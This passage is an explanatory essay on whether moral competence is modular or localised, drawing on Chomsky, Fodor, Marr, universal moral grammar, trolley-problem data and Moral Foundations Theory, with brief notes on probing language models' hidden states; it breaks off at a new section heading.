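# Is moral competence modular and localised in brains and in neural networks?

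## What does it mean to call moral competence modular or localised?

People make moral judgments all day, mostly without effort. A woman on a bus sees a man pick up a wallet that another passenger has dropped, look around, and slip it into his coat. She judges at once, without meaning to, that he has done something wrong, and most of the other passengers would agree. Psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what in her produced that judgment.

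On one view, she has a moral faculty, a part of the mind that handles right and wrong much as other parts handle colour or grammar, and that perhaps sits in an identifiable part of the brain. On the rival view, her judgment comes entirely from general abilities working together: she has learned that wallets belong to people, she can tell what the man intends from his glance around the bus, and she dislikes the thought of the owner's loss. Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which also produce moral verdicts and whose internal workings are much easier to inspect than a brain's.

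Much of the disagreement arises because people use "modular" and "localised" for several different properties, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Competence and performance

The whole debate relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as the use of that language on actual occasions. People who know their grammar still make false starts and abandon sentences when they are distracted or change their minds. One of Chomsky's examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", which obeys the rules of English although hardly anyone would choose to say it. He attributed the awkwardness of such sentences to limits of memory, intonation and style, all of which belong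 to performance.

Moral competence, by analogy, is the underlying capacity to reach moral judgments on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral performance is the judgments or acts that a person or a model produces, whatever their cause. The verdict on the bus is an example of performance. It is only indirect evidence of the woman's competence, because performance may not reflect competence.

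Performance can be worse than competence. In a 1981 experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain; the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. People preferred the certain option three to one. Other participants read that under the certain option 400 would die, which is the same outcome in different words, and their preference was almost exactly the reverse. The wording is not morally relevant, so something other than competence affected the choices of at least one group. The result doesn't show whether the wording interfered with a sound capacity, as a long gap between "called" and "up" interferes with a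 sound grammar, or whether people have no settled capacity for choices like this one. A defender of moral competence can always attribute an awkward finding to performance, but that explanation is weak without an independent account of what interfered.

Performance can also be better than competence, as with a pupil who has memorised the answers to a test. The facsimile problem is the worry that a language model may likewise produce what looks like moral judgment without having the capacity for it.

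Chomsky also warned that speakers follow rules they are unaware of, and that what they report about those rules may be false. People's explanations of their moral judgments can be similarly unreliable. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) told people a story about a brother and sister who commit incest and take extraordinary precautions against pregnancy. Many condemned the pair and cited the danger of birth defects. When reminded of the precautions, they dropped that reason but kept their verdict, saying, "I don't know why it's wrong, it just is." Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and concluded that reasoning mostly comes after the verdict, to defend it. Defenders of universal moral grammar, the theory that people share unconscious and largely innate principles of moral judgment, can take the same finding as a sign that people cannot consciously access those principles. According to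 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral psychologists now think that people make many moral judgments almost instantly but can also reason their way to new ones in hard cases.

### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its classic sense in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed nine features of modules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) discusses in turn. A system counts as a module if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree, and some features matter more than others.

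A system is domain-specific if it deals with a narrow subject matter, as a face-recognition system deals with faces. A moral module would respond to theft, cruelty and broken promises but not to a chess problem. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1992) believed they had found something like this with the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle in which people must pick the cards that would show whether an if-then rule has been broken. Most people go wrong when the rule links numbers and colours, but they do much better when it forbids drinking below a certain age. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people have a specialised capacity for spotting violations of social rules. Many social rules are not moral ones, though, so even if the inference is sound, it leaves open how much of morality such a capacity would cover.

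Fodor cared most about encapsulation. An encapsulated system uses only its input and its own store of information, and cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even after the viewer has measured them. Moral dumbfounding seems similar, since people still judged the incest wrong after accepting that no child would come of it. But everyday counterexamples are easy to find. A stranger cutting open a man's abdomen is horrifying until one learns that she is a surgeon, and then the judgment changes completely. Treating her profession as part of the input does not show that the judgment is encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if everything a system draws on while it works counts as input, then every system is encapsulated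 and the criterion is empty.

Two further marks of modularity, speed and mandatory operation, fit the woman on the bus rather well. A fast process, in Fodor's sense, takes about half a second or less; people matching pictures to descriptions get 96 per cent right when each picture appears for 167 milliseconds. Many moral reactions seem to be about that fast, although a juror's verdict is not. A mandatory process runs whether or not anyone wants it to. Just as a native speaker cannot hear English as mere noise, the woman could not see the wallet being taken as a mere hand movement, though she could still choose how to respond.

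Fixed neural location is a demanding mark, because a system is localised in the strong sense only if it occupies a limited amount of circuitry and that circuitry does nothing else. For morality, that would mean a patch of brain that responds to a deliberate injury but not to an equally upsetting accident. Researchers have proposed strongly localised systems for colour, motion and faces, but even these are disputed. The "face area", for example, is also involved in perceiving cars and birds.

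Characteristic breakdown means damage can remove one ability and leave the others intact. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces but may be otherwise normal. The moral counterpart would be a patient who could still reason, remember and read other people's feelings but could no longer tell a theft from a loan.

The remaining marks of modularity are limited access, shallow output and a regular timetable of development. Limited access means that only the end product reaches consciousness. A shallow output is simple, such as a plain "wrong" with no theory of property. Language, for example, develops on a regular timetable, with children speaking single words at about 12 months and using complex grammar at about 24.

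Fodor thought that perception and language were modular, but that the central systems, which settle what to believe and what to do, were not, because anything a person knows may bear on what she ought to believe. Moral judgment looks much the same. Offering a guest a slice of cake is kind, but it may be attempted murder if the host knows that the cake contains almonds and that the guest is allergic to them. Judging the act therefore takes knowledge of food, medicine and the people involved. By Fodor's standard, an encapsulated system for all of moral judgment is improbable, but a narrower one, such as a quick alarm at the sight of someone being hurt, is still possible.

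### Modules without encapsulation

Evolutionary psychologists deliberately use the word more loosely. Barrett and Kurzban argue in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) that a module is defined by its functional specialisation, meaning that it does a particular job, as an organ of the body does. They see no reason to expect one list of features to cover all the parts of the mind, since none covers the liver, the eye and the hair follicle.

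Their account separates the information a mechanism can access from what it does with that information. An internet search engine can access the entire web but still processes it in one specialised way. Similarly, enzymes share a pool of molecules, but each binds only those that fit it. On this account, encapsulation can vary in degree and in the kind of information it blocks. People hesitate to eat fudge shaped like faeces even when they know it is fudge, so the system behind disgust seems to be closed to that piece of knowledge, though it need not be closed to all others. A moral module of this sort could draw information about the almonds, the allergy and the host's knowledge from anywhere in the mind, provided it did something specialised with that information, such as computing a degree of blame.

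The surgeon is therefore not a counterexample to a module in the weaker sense, which raises the question of what would be. Barrett and Kurzban answer that a proper hypothesis specifies which inputs should affect the mechanism, so experimenters can test it by varying those inputs. They also allow that the mechanisms may prove more general than evolutionary psychologists expect. Yet they hold that practically every system in the brain can count as modular, and that a yes-or-no answer about any one of them is not much use. Critics object to this breadth, and *Back to the Fodor-modules* argues that the relaxed notions of a module, theirs included, are uninformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that without encapsulation, modularity does less to explain why damage to one system should spare its neighbours.

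The complaint is fair against the claim that moral judgment uses specialised mechanisms, but much less fair against a detailed hypothesis about one of them. A usable definition lies between the two camps. A module is a mental or computational part that does one kind of job largely independently of the rest of the system. A mechanism that assigned blame would be a moral module if it could change or fail while most other abilities kept working. A mechanism that judged how good or bad anything was, including food, would be too general to count, however much moral judgment depended on it.

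People can also have a capacity without having a module for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a common assumption that an ability is not a distinct faculty if other abilities together explain it. Descartes, for example, denied that there was a faculty of judgment because he thought judgments came from the will and the intellect together. Those who deny a moral faculty can argue the same way, accepting that people are morally competent but attributing this competence to learning, valuation and the reading of other minds.

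### Four claims that travel together

Fodor's list combines division of labour, location and origin, which helps explain why later writers slide from one to another. At least four claims need separating. Moral competence is modular if a distinct part of the system handles moral tasks. It is localised if a small, identifiable part of the brain or network implements it. It is innate if its development is largely set in advance, with experience triggering it more than teaching it. It is unified if a single system, or a single representation of good and bad, serves all moral topics.

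A module can be spread over the whole brain. Barrett and Kurzban compare the brain to a stereo, in which each wire has its own function but the wires cross and overlap, so cutting out a three-inch square would wreck several functions without cleanly removing any of them. They expect many mental mechanisms to be like this. Conversely, a small region can matter a great deal to an ability without being devoted to it. Broca's area, once thought to serve speech production alone, also has a role in recognising and sequencing actions.

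We can infer little about whether an ability is innate from whether it is localised in the brain. Reading is a few thousand years old, too recent for a dedicated system to have evolved, yet in literate adults a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words. Barrett and Kurzban think it plausible that heavy practice creates new modules for skills such as reading and chess. A moral module might develop in the same way, through years of scolding, gossip and apology. An innate ability also need not be modular. Babies are born able to learn from reward, for example, and they use that ability with things as different as milk, faces and toys.

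Unity is the claim people most often forget to state. Someone with separate modules for harm, fairness and purity would have modular moral competence, but it would not be unified. If someone else judged everything, including moral questions and restaurants, on a single scale of good and bad, her moral judgments would have a unified basis without a moral module.

The most prized finding from studies of brain damage is a double dissociation, in which one patient's injury impairs ability A and spares B, while another's impairs B and spares A. This is strong evidence that A and B depend on distinct processes. The absence of a double dissociation is much weaker evidence against distinct processes. Barrett and Kurzban point out that a computer's motherboard is modular in both function and layout, yet if someone hit it with a hammer, nobody could infer its design from the damage.

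### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that explaining an information-processing system means answering three questions: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical material carries out that procedure. An answer to one question leaves the other two largely open. A shop till, for example, adds numbers, but it may add in decimal or binary, and with cogs or transistors.

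Chomsky's grammar belongs at the level of the problem. He insisted that it was not a model of a speaker, because it describes what a speaker knows but not the steps by which anyone builds a sentence. A theory of moral competence can likewise describe what people know without describing how they reach a verdict. Suppose it holds that blame rises with the harm done and with the intention to do it. Two people might both fit the theory, although one imagines herself in the victim's place and the other recalls a rule. Moral and non-moral thinking could also share tissue but follow different procedures, just as a single laptop processor can run both a chess program and a spreadsheet. A person and a language model can give the same verdicts on a hundred cases with nothing in common physically, and that agreement does not show whether they use the same procedure.

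Some of the dispute over modules may come from confusing levels of analysis. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that the two sides talk past each other, because defenders of a thoroughly modular mind are discussing what mechanisms are for, while opponents are discussing whether parts of the mind escape central control. Egeland (2024) replied that most defenders also claim domain specificity, and that some opponents reject modularity because they deny that claim. Egeland's reply seems right for morality, because whether any mechanism works only on moral matters is a substantive question, and one side is mistaken about it.

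### Brains and language models

A few terms from neuroscience recur in the evidence. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The woman on the bus would be using it if she realised that the man had mistaken the wallet for his own, and changed her verdict. Researchers link theory of mind to the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), towards the back and side of the brain. They link emotion and valuation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen while a person lies in a scanner. It measures blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, so Barrett and Kurzban advise caution when two tasks activate the same region, because the region may contain one general mechanism or two specialised ones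 too close together for the scanner to separate. Activity in two different regions is better evidence of two mechanisms.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A hidden state is the list at one token's position after one layer. Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In "the man kept the wallet because he thought it was his", for example, a head can bring information from "man" to "his". Other components then transform the list at each position separately, and the next layer starts from the result. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process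 until the answer is complete, whether that answer is a moral verdict or a recipe.

In a neural network, researchers often try to locate a property by finding a direction, a line in the space of hidden states along which the property varies, such as from good to bad. They can specify a direction exactly, even though it may draw on thousands of the numbers in a hidden state and no single number represents the property. To test whether a component affects the model's answer, they use activation patching. They might record the component's activity while the model reads that a man pocketed a wallet, copy that activity into a run in which he hands the wallet back, and see whether the model's verdict changes.

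## What would a single moral faculty compute?

The most detailed theory of a single moral faculty is universal moral grammar. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail describes it at the highest of Marr's three levels, which specifies the problem the mind solves when someone judges an act. He also assumes that the solution is modular. He suggests that ordinary people are intuitive lawyers who sort acts into categories such as battery without needing to know the word.

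### The comparison with grammar

The theory grew out of a comparison the philosopher John Rawls made in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) between describing people's sense of justice and describing "the sense of grammaticalness that we have for the sentences of our native language". English speakers can tell at once that "Him loves her" is wrong, but few can say why. Linguists look for principles that sort sentences as speakers do, and these are much more elaborate than the rules in a school grammar book. Rawls expected a correct account of justice to go just as far beyond the maxims people cite. He never developed such an account, and his late book *Justice as Fairness* drops the comparison.

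Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser later turned the remark into a research programme. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman point out that acts, like sentences, are built from parts that stay the same in different combinations. "A mother hits her three-year-old for no reason" has the same parts as "a three-year-old hits his mother for no reason", yet most people condemn only the mother. Nobody could memorise a verdict for every possible act, so the mind must hold rules with slots for an agent, an intention, an action, a recipient and a consequence, and work out the verdict from what fills them.

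They also borrow Chomsky's idea that children are born with principles common to all languages and a few parameters that experience sets. One parameter might determine whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. Similarly, a moral principle against killing could be universal, while parameters determined the exceptions. Hauser and colleagues mention honour killing, which some cultures have expected an adulterous wife's relatives to carry out, while others have expected her husband to do so.

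The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in a commentary printed with Hauser and colleagues' chapter, doubts that moral differences work like grammatical parameters. A grammatical parameter has only a few settings, whereas one culture or another allows its members to harm animals, children, criminals, women, outsiders or the old, and the harm allowed ranges from brief pain to death. People who disagree about capital punishment also don't seem to differ only in the setting of a single parameter. Calling every exception a parameter would only relabel the variation. Hauser and colleagues say that the analogy with language could be based on some other version of Chomsky's theory. That may be so, but then something other than parameters has to limit how far moralities can differ, and they don't say what.

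It is also unclear what in morality corresponds to grammaticality. If almost all English speakers reject a sentence, it is ungrammatical in English, and there is no further fact they could be wrong about. People don't treat moral verdicts this way. Prinz remarks that nobody starts a war over whether nouns go before adjectives, whereas people in moral conflicts think the other side is mistaken. Defenders can answer that they are describing how people judge, which needn't settle whether those judgments are correct.

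That answer is good enough for psychology, but it doesn't settle which verdicts count as data. Linguists discount slips of the tongue, and Rawls wanted to discount moral judgments that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. Ron Mallon, the chapter's other commentator, raises a harder case. In a 1993 experiment by Petrinovich and colleagues, people deciding whom to save favoured relatives over strangers. That preference could be a rule of the moral faculty or a distortion of its output, and Hauser and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether such biases belong to competence or performance. Until they decide, it is hard to say what the theory predicts about judgments involving relatives.

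### From a story to a verdict

Universal moral grammar is most exact about trolley problems, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, Denise can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, Frank can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Each act kills one person and saves five, so neither "killing is wrong" nor "save as many as you can" explains why most people judge the two cases differently.

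The stories don't mention means, side effects or battery. On Mikhail's account, the reader's mind supplies these in five steps. First, it puts the events of Denise's story in chronological order: she throws the switch, the trolley turns, it hits the man, and he dies. Second, it works out what caused what, partly from the verbs, since "Denise killed him" means that she did something that caused his death. Third, it marks a death as a bad effect and the prevention of a death as a good one. Fourth, it assigns intentions. Unless the story suggests otherwise, it presumes that Denise is aiming at the good effect, and treats whatever she must bring about to achieve it as her means. Fifth, it checks whether she does anything in a forbidden category, such as battery, which is harmful contact without consent. The trolley striking the man is a harmful contact, and he presumably hasn't consented to it,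 because he wants to live.

Mikhail draws the result as a tree. The trunk runs from the agent's first movement, through everything she does as a means, up to her goal. Side branches show the effects she foresees but doesn't need. Two rules then determine the verdict. The ban on intentional battery forbids deliberately causing harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented. The doctrine of double effect allows an act with a foreseen bad effect if the agent intends the good effect, doesn't intend the bad one as either a goal or a means, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option is available.

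For Denise, the collision with the man is on a side branch, because her plan would work just as well if he stepped off the track. For Frank, it is on the trunk, because without the collision nobody is saved. But the two cases also differ in other ways, such as Frank's use of his hands, so philosophers devised a pair of loop cases that differ less. Ned can send the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five, where only the body of a heavy man will slow it down. Oscar has the same switch and loop, but a heavy object behind the man will slow the trolley.

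| Case | Route from the act to the rescue | Hitting the man is | Verdict of the two rules | People who called the act permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (Denise) | throw switch → trolley turns away | a side effect | permitted | 89% |
| Footbridge (Frank) | push man → trolley hits man → trolley stops | a means | forbidden | 11% |
| Loop, man as obstacle (Ned) | throw switch → trolley hits man → trolley slows | a means | forbidden | 55% |
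| Loop, object as obstacle (Oscar) | throw switch → trolley hits object → trolley slows | a side effect | permitted | 72% |

The percentages come from some 5,000 people, most of them from English-speaking countries, who visited a website run by Hauser and colleagues. The researchers analysed only each person's first answer, so nobody was trying to be consistent with an earlier one.

The order of the four figures fits the theory, but their sizes fit it much less well. A majority allowed Ned's act, which the two rules forbid. If everyone who would allow Ned's act would also allow Oscar's, then 55 per cent of people allow both, 28 per cent forbid both, and only 17 per cent allow Oscar's but forbid Ned's, as double effect implies. The gap between Denise and Frank is 78 points, so most of it probably comes from something other than the difference between means and side effects.

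A later experiment by the same group, with about 300 people, used 18 pairs of dilemmas to test three principles: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. The judgments supported the principles in 17 of the 18 pairs. Frank causes harm by physical contact and Ned doesn't, which would help to explain why people judge Frank so much more harshly. A defender of moral grammar can add a rule about contact, and the theory stays testable as long as each added rule must also predict verdicts on new cases.

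Mikhail has also revised his own rules. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) explains that the legal textbook formula he first used for battery left out two requirements, that the contact be harmful and that a voluntary act, rather than an omission, produce it. He now separates the basic wrong, which consists of an act, an intention and a harmful contact, from defences such as consent. A surgeon who cuts a patient open meets the basic definition, but the patient's consent defeats the charge. Mikhail thinks some animals may share the first stage, while the second may be uniquely human. The scheme handles many cases well, but we would expect tort law to match intuition whether or not the intuitions come from an innate grammar, because the lawyers who drafted these definitions had ordinary moral intuitions themselves.

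### Moral rules and the understanding of action

Most of the steps in Mikhail's procedure are useful outside morality. A gardener digs up part of the lawn as a means of planting a tree and tramples some daisies as a side effect, and anyone watching can tell the means from the side effect without judging her. Prinz and Mallon object that recognising order in time, cause and intention is part of understanding action in general. Prinz adds that psychopaths can recognise that one person is deliberately hurting another, although they respond abnormally to moral rules.

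Hauser and colleagues reply that they have always held that general systems supply the representations of actions, intentions and consequences, and that the moral faculty consists of the principles that combine these into a verdict. This position is sensible, but it makes the faculty much smaller, because the tree, the elaborate part of the theory, now belongs to the general systems and the faculty keeps only a short list of rules. They even allow that the three principles from their experiment may operate before the moral faculty receives any input. If so, the same principles should also influence non-moral judgments, and they call the search for such cases important future work. One could, for instance, teach people a game with arbitrary penalties and see whether they punish a forbidden move more heavily when a player makes it as a means than when it is a side effect.

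Mallon's main objection relies on the distinction between Marr's levels. Rules can describe judgments correctly without being anywhere in the head. He takes an example from the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2005), who noticed that double effect has separate requirements, including that the good outweigh the bad and that the agent not intend the bad. One mental system might weigh harms and benefits while another reacts negatively to intended harm. Together they would produce roughly the verdicts of double effect without any part of the mind containing that doctrine. Hauser and colleagues accept the distinction and say they are looking for the principles in the head, which they hope to reach by first finding principles that fit the judgments. But we can't tell from the trolley percentages whether there is one system or two, because both designs predict them.

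### Verdicts without reasons

Defenders of moral grammar see something like Haidt's moral dumbfounding in the trolley cases. They argue that if people judge consistently but cannot state the principle behind their judgments, the principle must be unconscious.

Hauser and colleagues asked people who had judged two cases differently to justify the difference. They accepted any answer that identified a real factual difference between the cases and based the judgment on it. Even by this lenient standard, only 30 per cent gave an adequate justification for Denise and Frank, and 13 per cent for Ned and Oscar. Many said they had relied on a gut feeling, or appealed to the number of lives in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other without reconciling the two.

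These results are strong evidence against the idea that people reason their way to the verdict from a principle they could state, but weaker evidence for a hidden grammar. Hauser and colleagues compare moral knowledge to that of a baseball fielder, who can run to the right spot for a catch without being able to describe the ball's path. Fielders improve with practice, and no one attributes their skill to an innate faculty for baseball. Mallon adds that people who cite unreconciled considerations may be accurately reporting that several systems are producing conflicting responses.

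People's access to the principles also varies more than the analogy with grammar would suggest. In the experiment with 18 pairs, 80 per cent could state the principle about action and omission, 60 per cent the one about contact, and only 30 per cent the one about means and side effects. Hauser and colleagues also suspect that learning a moral principle may change how people judge, whereas knowing the rules of syntax does not change how linguists speak. They concede that the moral faculty may therefore lack the encapsulation they attribute to language.

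### Where emotion comes in

In the strong version of the theory, an unconscious analysis of the act produces the verdict, and emotion follows. Emotion is then part of performance, so someone whose emotional circuits stopped working would judge normally but might behave badly. In the weak version, the analysis still comes first but may lead to a verdict only through emotion or reasoning. Almost everyone can accept the weak version, because nobody can be outraged by a theft without first noticing that something has been taken.

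Prinz's view is incompatible with the strong version. He thinks a moral judgment consists of an emotion together with a representation of the act. On his account, to believe that stealing is wrong is to have a lasting disposition, which he calls a sentiment, to feel angry at others who steal and guilty if one steals. He explains the trolley verdicts by a strong feeling against killing and a weaker one in favour of helping. The feeling against killing outweighs the other in Frank's case, because his push is a vivid, typical killing, but not in Denise's, which is a borderline killing. Ned's case is more violent to imagine than Denise's, and Ned must intend the man to be crushed.

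The cases of Ned and Oscar are difficult for simple emotional accounts, because both men just flip a switch. Prinz answers that Ned's act is the more typical killing, since the death in Oscar's case is a by-product. But that explanation relies on the distinction between means and side effects that moral grammar was designed to capture. Prinz adds that this distinction affects the verdict through the strength of a feeling. He predicts that making one option more vivid or upsetting should shift people's answers even if the causal structure stays the same, and that psychopaths' answers should shift less.

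Mikhail argues for the opposite order, in which people are upset by these stories because they have already classified the acts as serious wrongs. He went through 25 dilemmas that the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues had used as "personal", emotionally engaging cases, and found that 22 described battery or homicide, two described rape or sexual battery, and one described a negligent failure to rescue. His count shows that Greene's dilemmas differed in more than emotional force, but it cannot show whether the classification or the emotion came first, because a violent crime both meets the legal definition and upsets the reader.

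Hauser and colleagues also suggest that Prinz's "sentiment" is simply their moral faculty under another name, since it takes in a representation of an act and produces a moral response. But that doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether the mechanism is specific to morality. It isn't specific if ordinary emotional learning attaches the sentiment to stealing, just as it might attach fear to dogs.

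### What children could learn

English-speaking children say "Frank's foolish" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", although nobody teaches them the rule and nobody corrects them, since they don't make the mistake. Chomsky and his followers conclude that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus: if people know more than their experience could have taught them, the rest must be innate.

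Dwyer made the moral version of the argument in 1999. Small children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They judge that if a teacher allowed it, hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas to school would be fine. Yet parents say "don't do that" about both, often in the same tone. Mikhail points to other early abilities. Children of three or four use a person's purpose to distinguish two acts with the same result, and slightly older children excuse people for mistakes about the facts but not for mistakes about morality.

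Prinz replies that moral instruction is much richer than instruction in grammar. Adults scold children, punish them and withdraw affection, and they show anger when they talk about wrongs the children have never committed. A child who feels sad after a scolding comes to associate the sadness with the act, and by copying her parents' anger she learns to condemn the same act in others. This requires only ordinary emotions, imitation and the ability to classify actions. Prinz calls his account a just-so story, and it shows at most that children could learn moral rules this way. It also explains how a child learns "hitting is wrong" better than it explains how she would arrive at a fine distinction no parent has ever mentioned.

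In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols and colleagues proposed that children learn the scope of a rule by Bayesian inference, weighing each hypothesis by how well it predicts the examples they see. Suppose a child is unsure whether a rule forbids only causing a certain harm or also forbids letting it happen, and the broader rule covers twice as many kinds of case. If her parents' examples are a fair sample of violations, each example of causing harm is twice as probable under the narrow rule. After five such examples, and none of letting harm happen, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32, to 1. Even a child who began by thinking the broad rule ten times as likely would now prefer the narrow one. She could therefore learn to distinguish doing harm from allowing it from a few examples, without anyone explaining the distinction.

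Adults in their experiments generalised unfamiliar rules in this way, and in transcripts of parents talking to young children, the rebukes were overwhelmingly for things the child had done. A nativist can fairly respond that the learner needs to be able to represent doing, allowing and intending before she can form hypotheses to compare, but Hauser and colleagues place those general concepts outside the moral faculty. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, describe a wider move in the field away from strong nativism and towards the study of moral learning.

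The distinction between means and side effects is a harder test for this approach than the one between doing and allowing. Parents often scold children for side effects, as when a child runs in to fetch a ball and leaves mud on the carpet. If most rebukes were for side effects, a Bayesian learner should conclude that side effects are as bad as intended harms. If children still judged intended harms more severely, the nativist would have a case much closer to that of "Joe's".

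## Could there be several moral modules, or none?

Universal moral grammar is mostly a theory about harm, but people also condemn soldiers who desert, teenagers who swear at their grandparents and tourists who sunbathe on a grave. Some psychologists conclude that there are several moral faculties. Others think morality is a separate mental domain but not a module, and still others think nothing in the mind is specifically moral.

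### Moral foundations

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) compares the moral mind to the tongue. All human tongues have the same five kinds of taste receptor, but cultures have developed very different cuisines to please them. Similarly, on this theory, everyone is born with a few moral sensitivities, or foundations, and each culture develops its own morality from them. The theory began with five foundations, and Haidt later proposed liberty as a sixth.

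| Foundation | Problem our ancestors faced | Original triggers | Triggers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | protecting helpless children | distress in one's own child | baby seals, cartoon characters |
| Fairness | gaining from partnerships | a partner who cheats or cooperates | a vending machine that keeps the money |
| Loyalty | holding a coalition together | a threat to the group | sports teams, nations |
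| Authority | getting on within a hierarchy | signs of high or low rank | bosses, respected professionals |
| Purity | avoiding infectious disease | waste, sick people | immigration, sex that people regard as deviant |

A foundation is a set of related modules. The theory uses "module" in Barrett and Kurzban's loose sense, not Fodor's. The last two columns use the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between what a module evolved to detect and what happens to set it off now. For example, mothers who noticed their children's distress raised more children to adulthood, but the mechanism that detects this distress also responds to childlike proportions, which puppies and cartoon characters share.

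Culture can change the triggers further, because some innate modules are templates that produce more specific modules as a child grows up. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods. By adulthood, she starts to bow automatically when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household is born with the same templates but may never develop this response, although she might still find it hard to call some older people by their first names.

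Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean organised in advance of experience, but not fixed. Their model is a 1988 experiment in which young rhesus monkeys watched a video of a frightened adult monkey. Those that saw the adult react to a toy snake became afraid of toy snakes after one viewing, but those that saw it react to plastic flowers did not become afraid of flowers. Graham and colleagues suppose that children are likewise prepared to learn revenge from vengeful adults, but not to learn love of their enemies from 20 years of Sunday stories. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test moral learning.

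More direct evidence comes from how people judge different kinds of wrong. In a 2011 study by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe, people cared a great deal whether an assault was deliberate or accidental, but much less whether a couple who committed incest knew they were related. If one mechanism computed blame from harm and intention, intention should matter about equally in both cases. Another group recorded tiny movements of facial muscles while people considered various wrongs. The muscle that wrinkles the nose in disgust was most active for purity violations, and the muscle that draws the brows together in anger was most active for violations of care. But the disgust muscle was second most active for unfairness, which the theory associates with anger and guilt. These results are better evidence that there are several kinds of moral reaction than that the theory's list of them is correct.

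The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks even that is too many. On his account, every moral judgment involves perceiving someone who intends harm and someone who suffers it. The writer Sam Harris similarly suggests that people who condemn the desecration of a Qur'an expect harm to follow, in this life or the next. Graham and colleagues object that this stretches "harm" to cover whatever people think is bad. The objection is reasonable, but Gray and a colleague pointed out in 2015 that the purity stories in these studies tend to be much weirder than the harm stories. Accidental incest is harder to imagine than an assault, so people may be reacting to the strangeness of the story rather than to a separate kind of wrong.

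Graham and colleagues also argue that a theory based only on harm cannot explain why people judge more harshly when something unrelated, such as a filthy desk, disgusts them. That effect has turned out to be weak evidence against such a theory. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments and found only a small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

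### Are the foundations modules?

In 2011, the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that a theory of innate moral modules is hand-waving unless it has support from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, or at least fits what those fields have found. Otherwise, the claim that people have a loyalty module may only restate the observation that people care about loyalty.

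Haidt and Joseph replied the same year with a more detailed account of moral modularity. As Graham and colleagues describe the dispute, they accept developmental psychology as a crucial test but refuse to identify circuits or genes. They argue that it is absurd to demand the genes for loyalty when nobody could find a set of genes that explained even 5 per cent of the variation in people's height.

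The comparison is out of date, since by 2022 geneticists had found variants that account for about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Its principle still holds, because twin studies had shown that height was heritable long before anyone found the variants. But Graham and colleagues also count the heritability of personality among the successes of nativism. That is a different matter, because heritability concerns differences between people, whereas a moral foundation is supposed to be shared by everyone.

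They add that psychologists should now discuss "how exactly moral knowledge is innate, not whether it is". *Conceptualizations of Knowledge in Structuring Approaches to Moral Development* objects that they never explain how. The theory has also become harder to test. Haidt and Joseph (2004) described nativism in *Intuitive ethics* as the view that all children in a reasonable environment develop ideas of fairness, harm and respect for authority, even if no adult teaches them these ideas. An adult with almost no respect for authority would be hard for that view to explain, but the later account allows for her, because her culture may have left the foundation undeveloped.

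Kevin Smith and colleagues (2016) reasoned that innate modules should give people fairly stable moral concerns, but found that individuals' scores on the moral foundations varied substantially over time. A defender can answer that questionnaires measure the opinions people endorse, which may change while the underlying modules do not. That may be true, but most of the evidence for the foundations comes from the same kind of questionnaire.

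Graham and colleagues say they would abandon the theory if any of four claims failed: that the moral mind has an innate first draft, that culture edits it, that intuition usually comes before reasoning, and that there is more than one foundation. Modularity is not among the four, and they say readers can accept the theory without it, so someone could accept all the foundations and still deny that there are any moral modules.

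### Morality as cooperation

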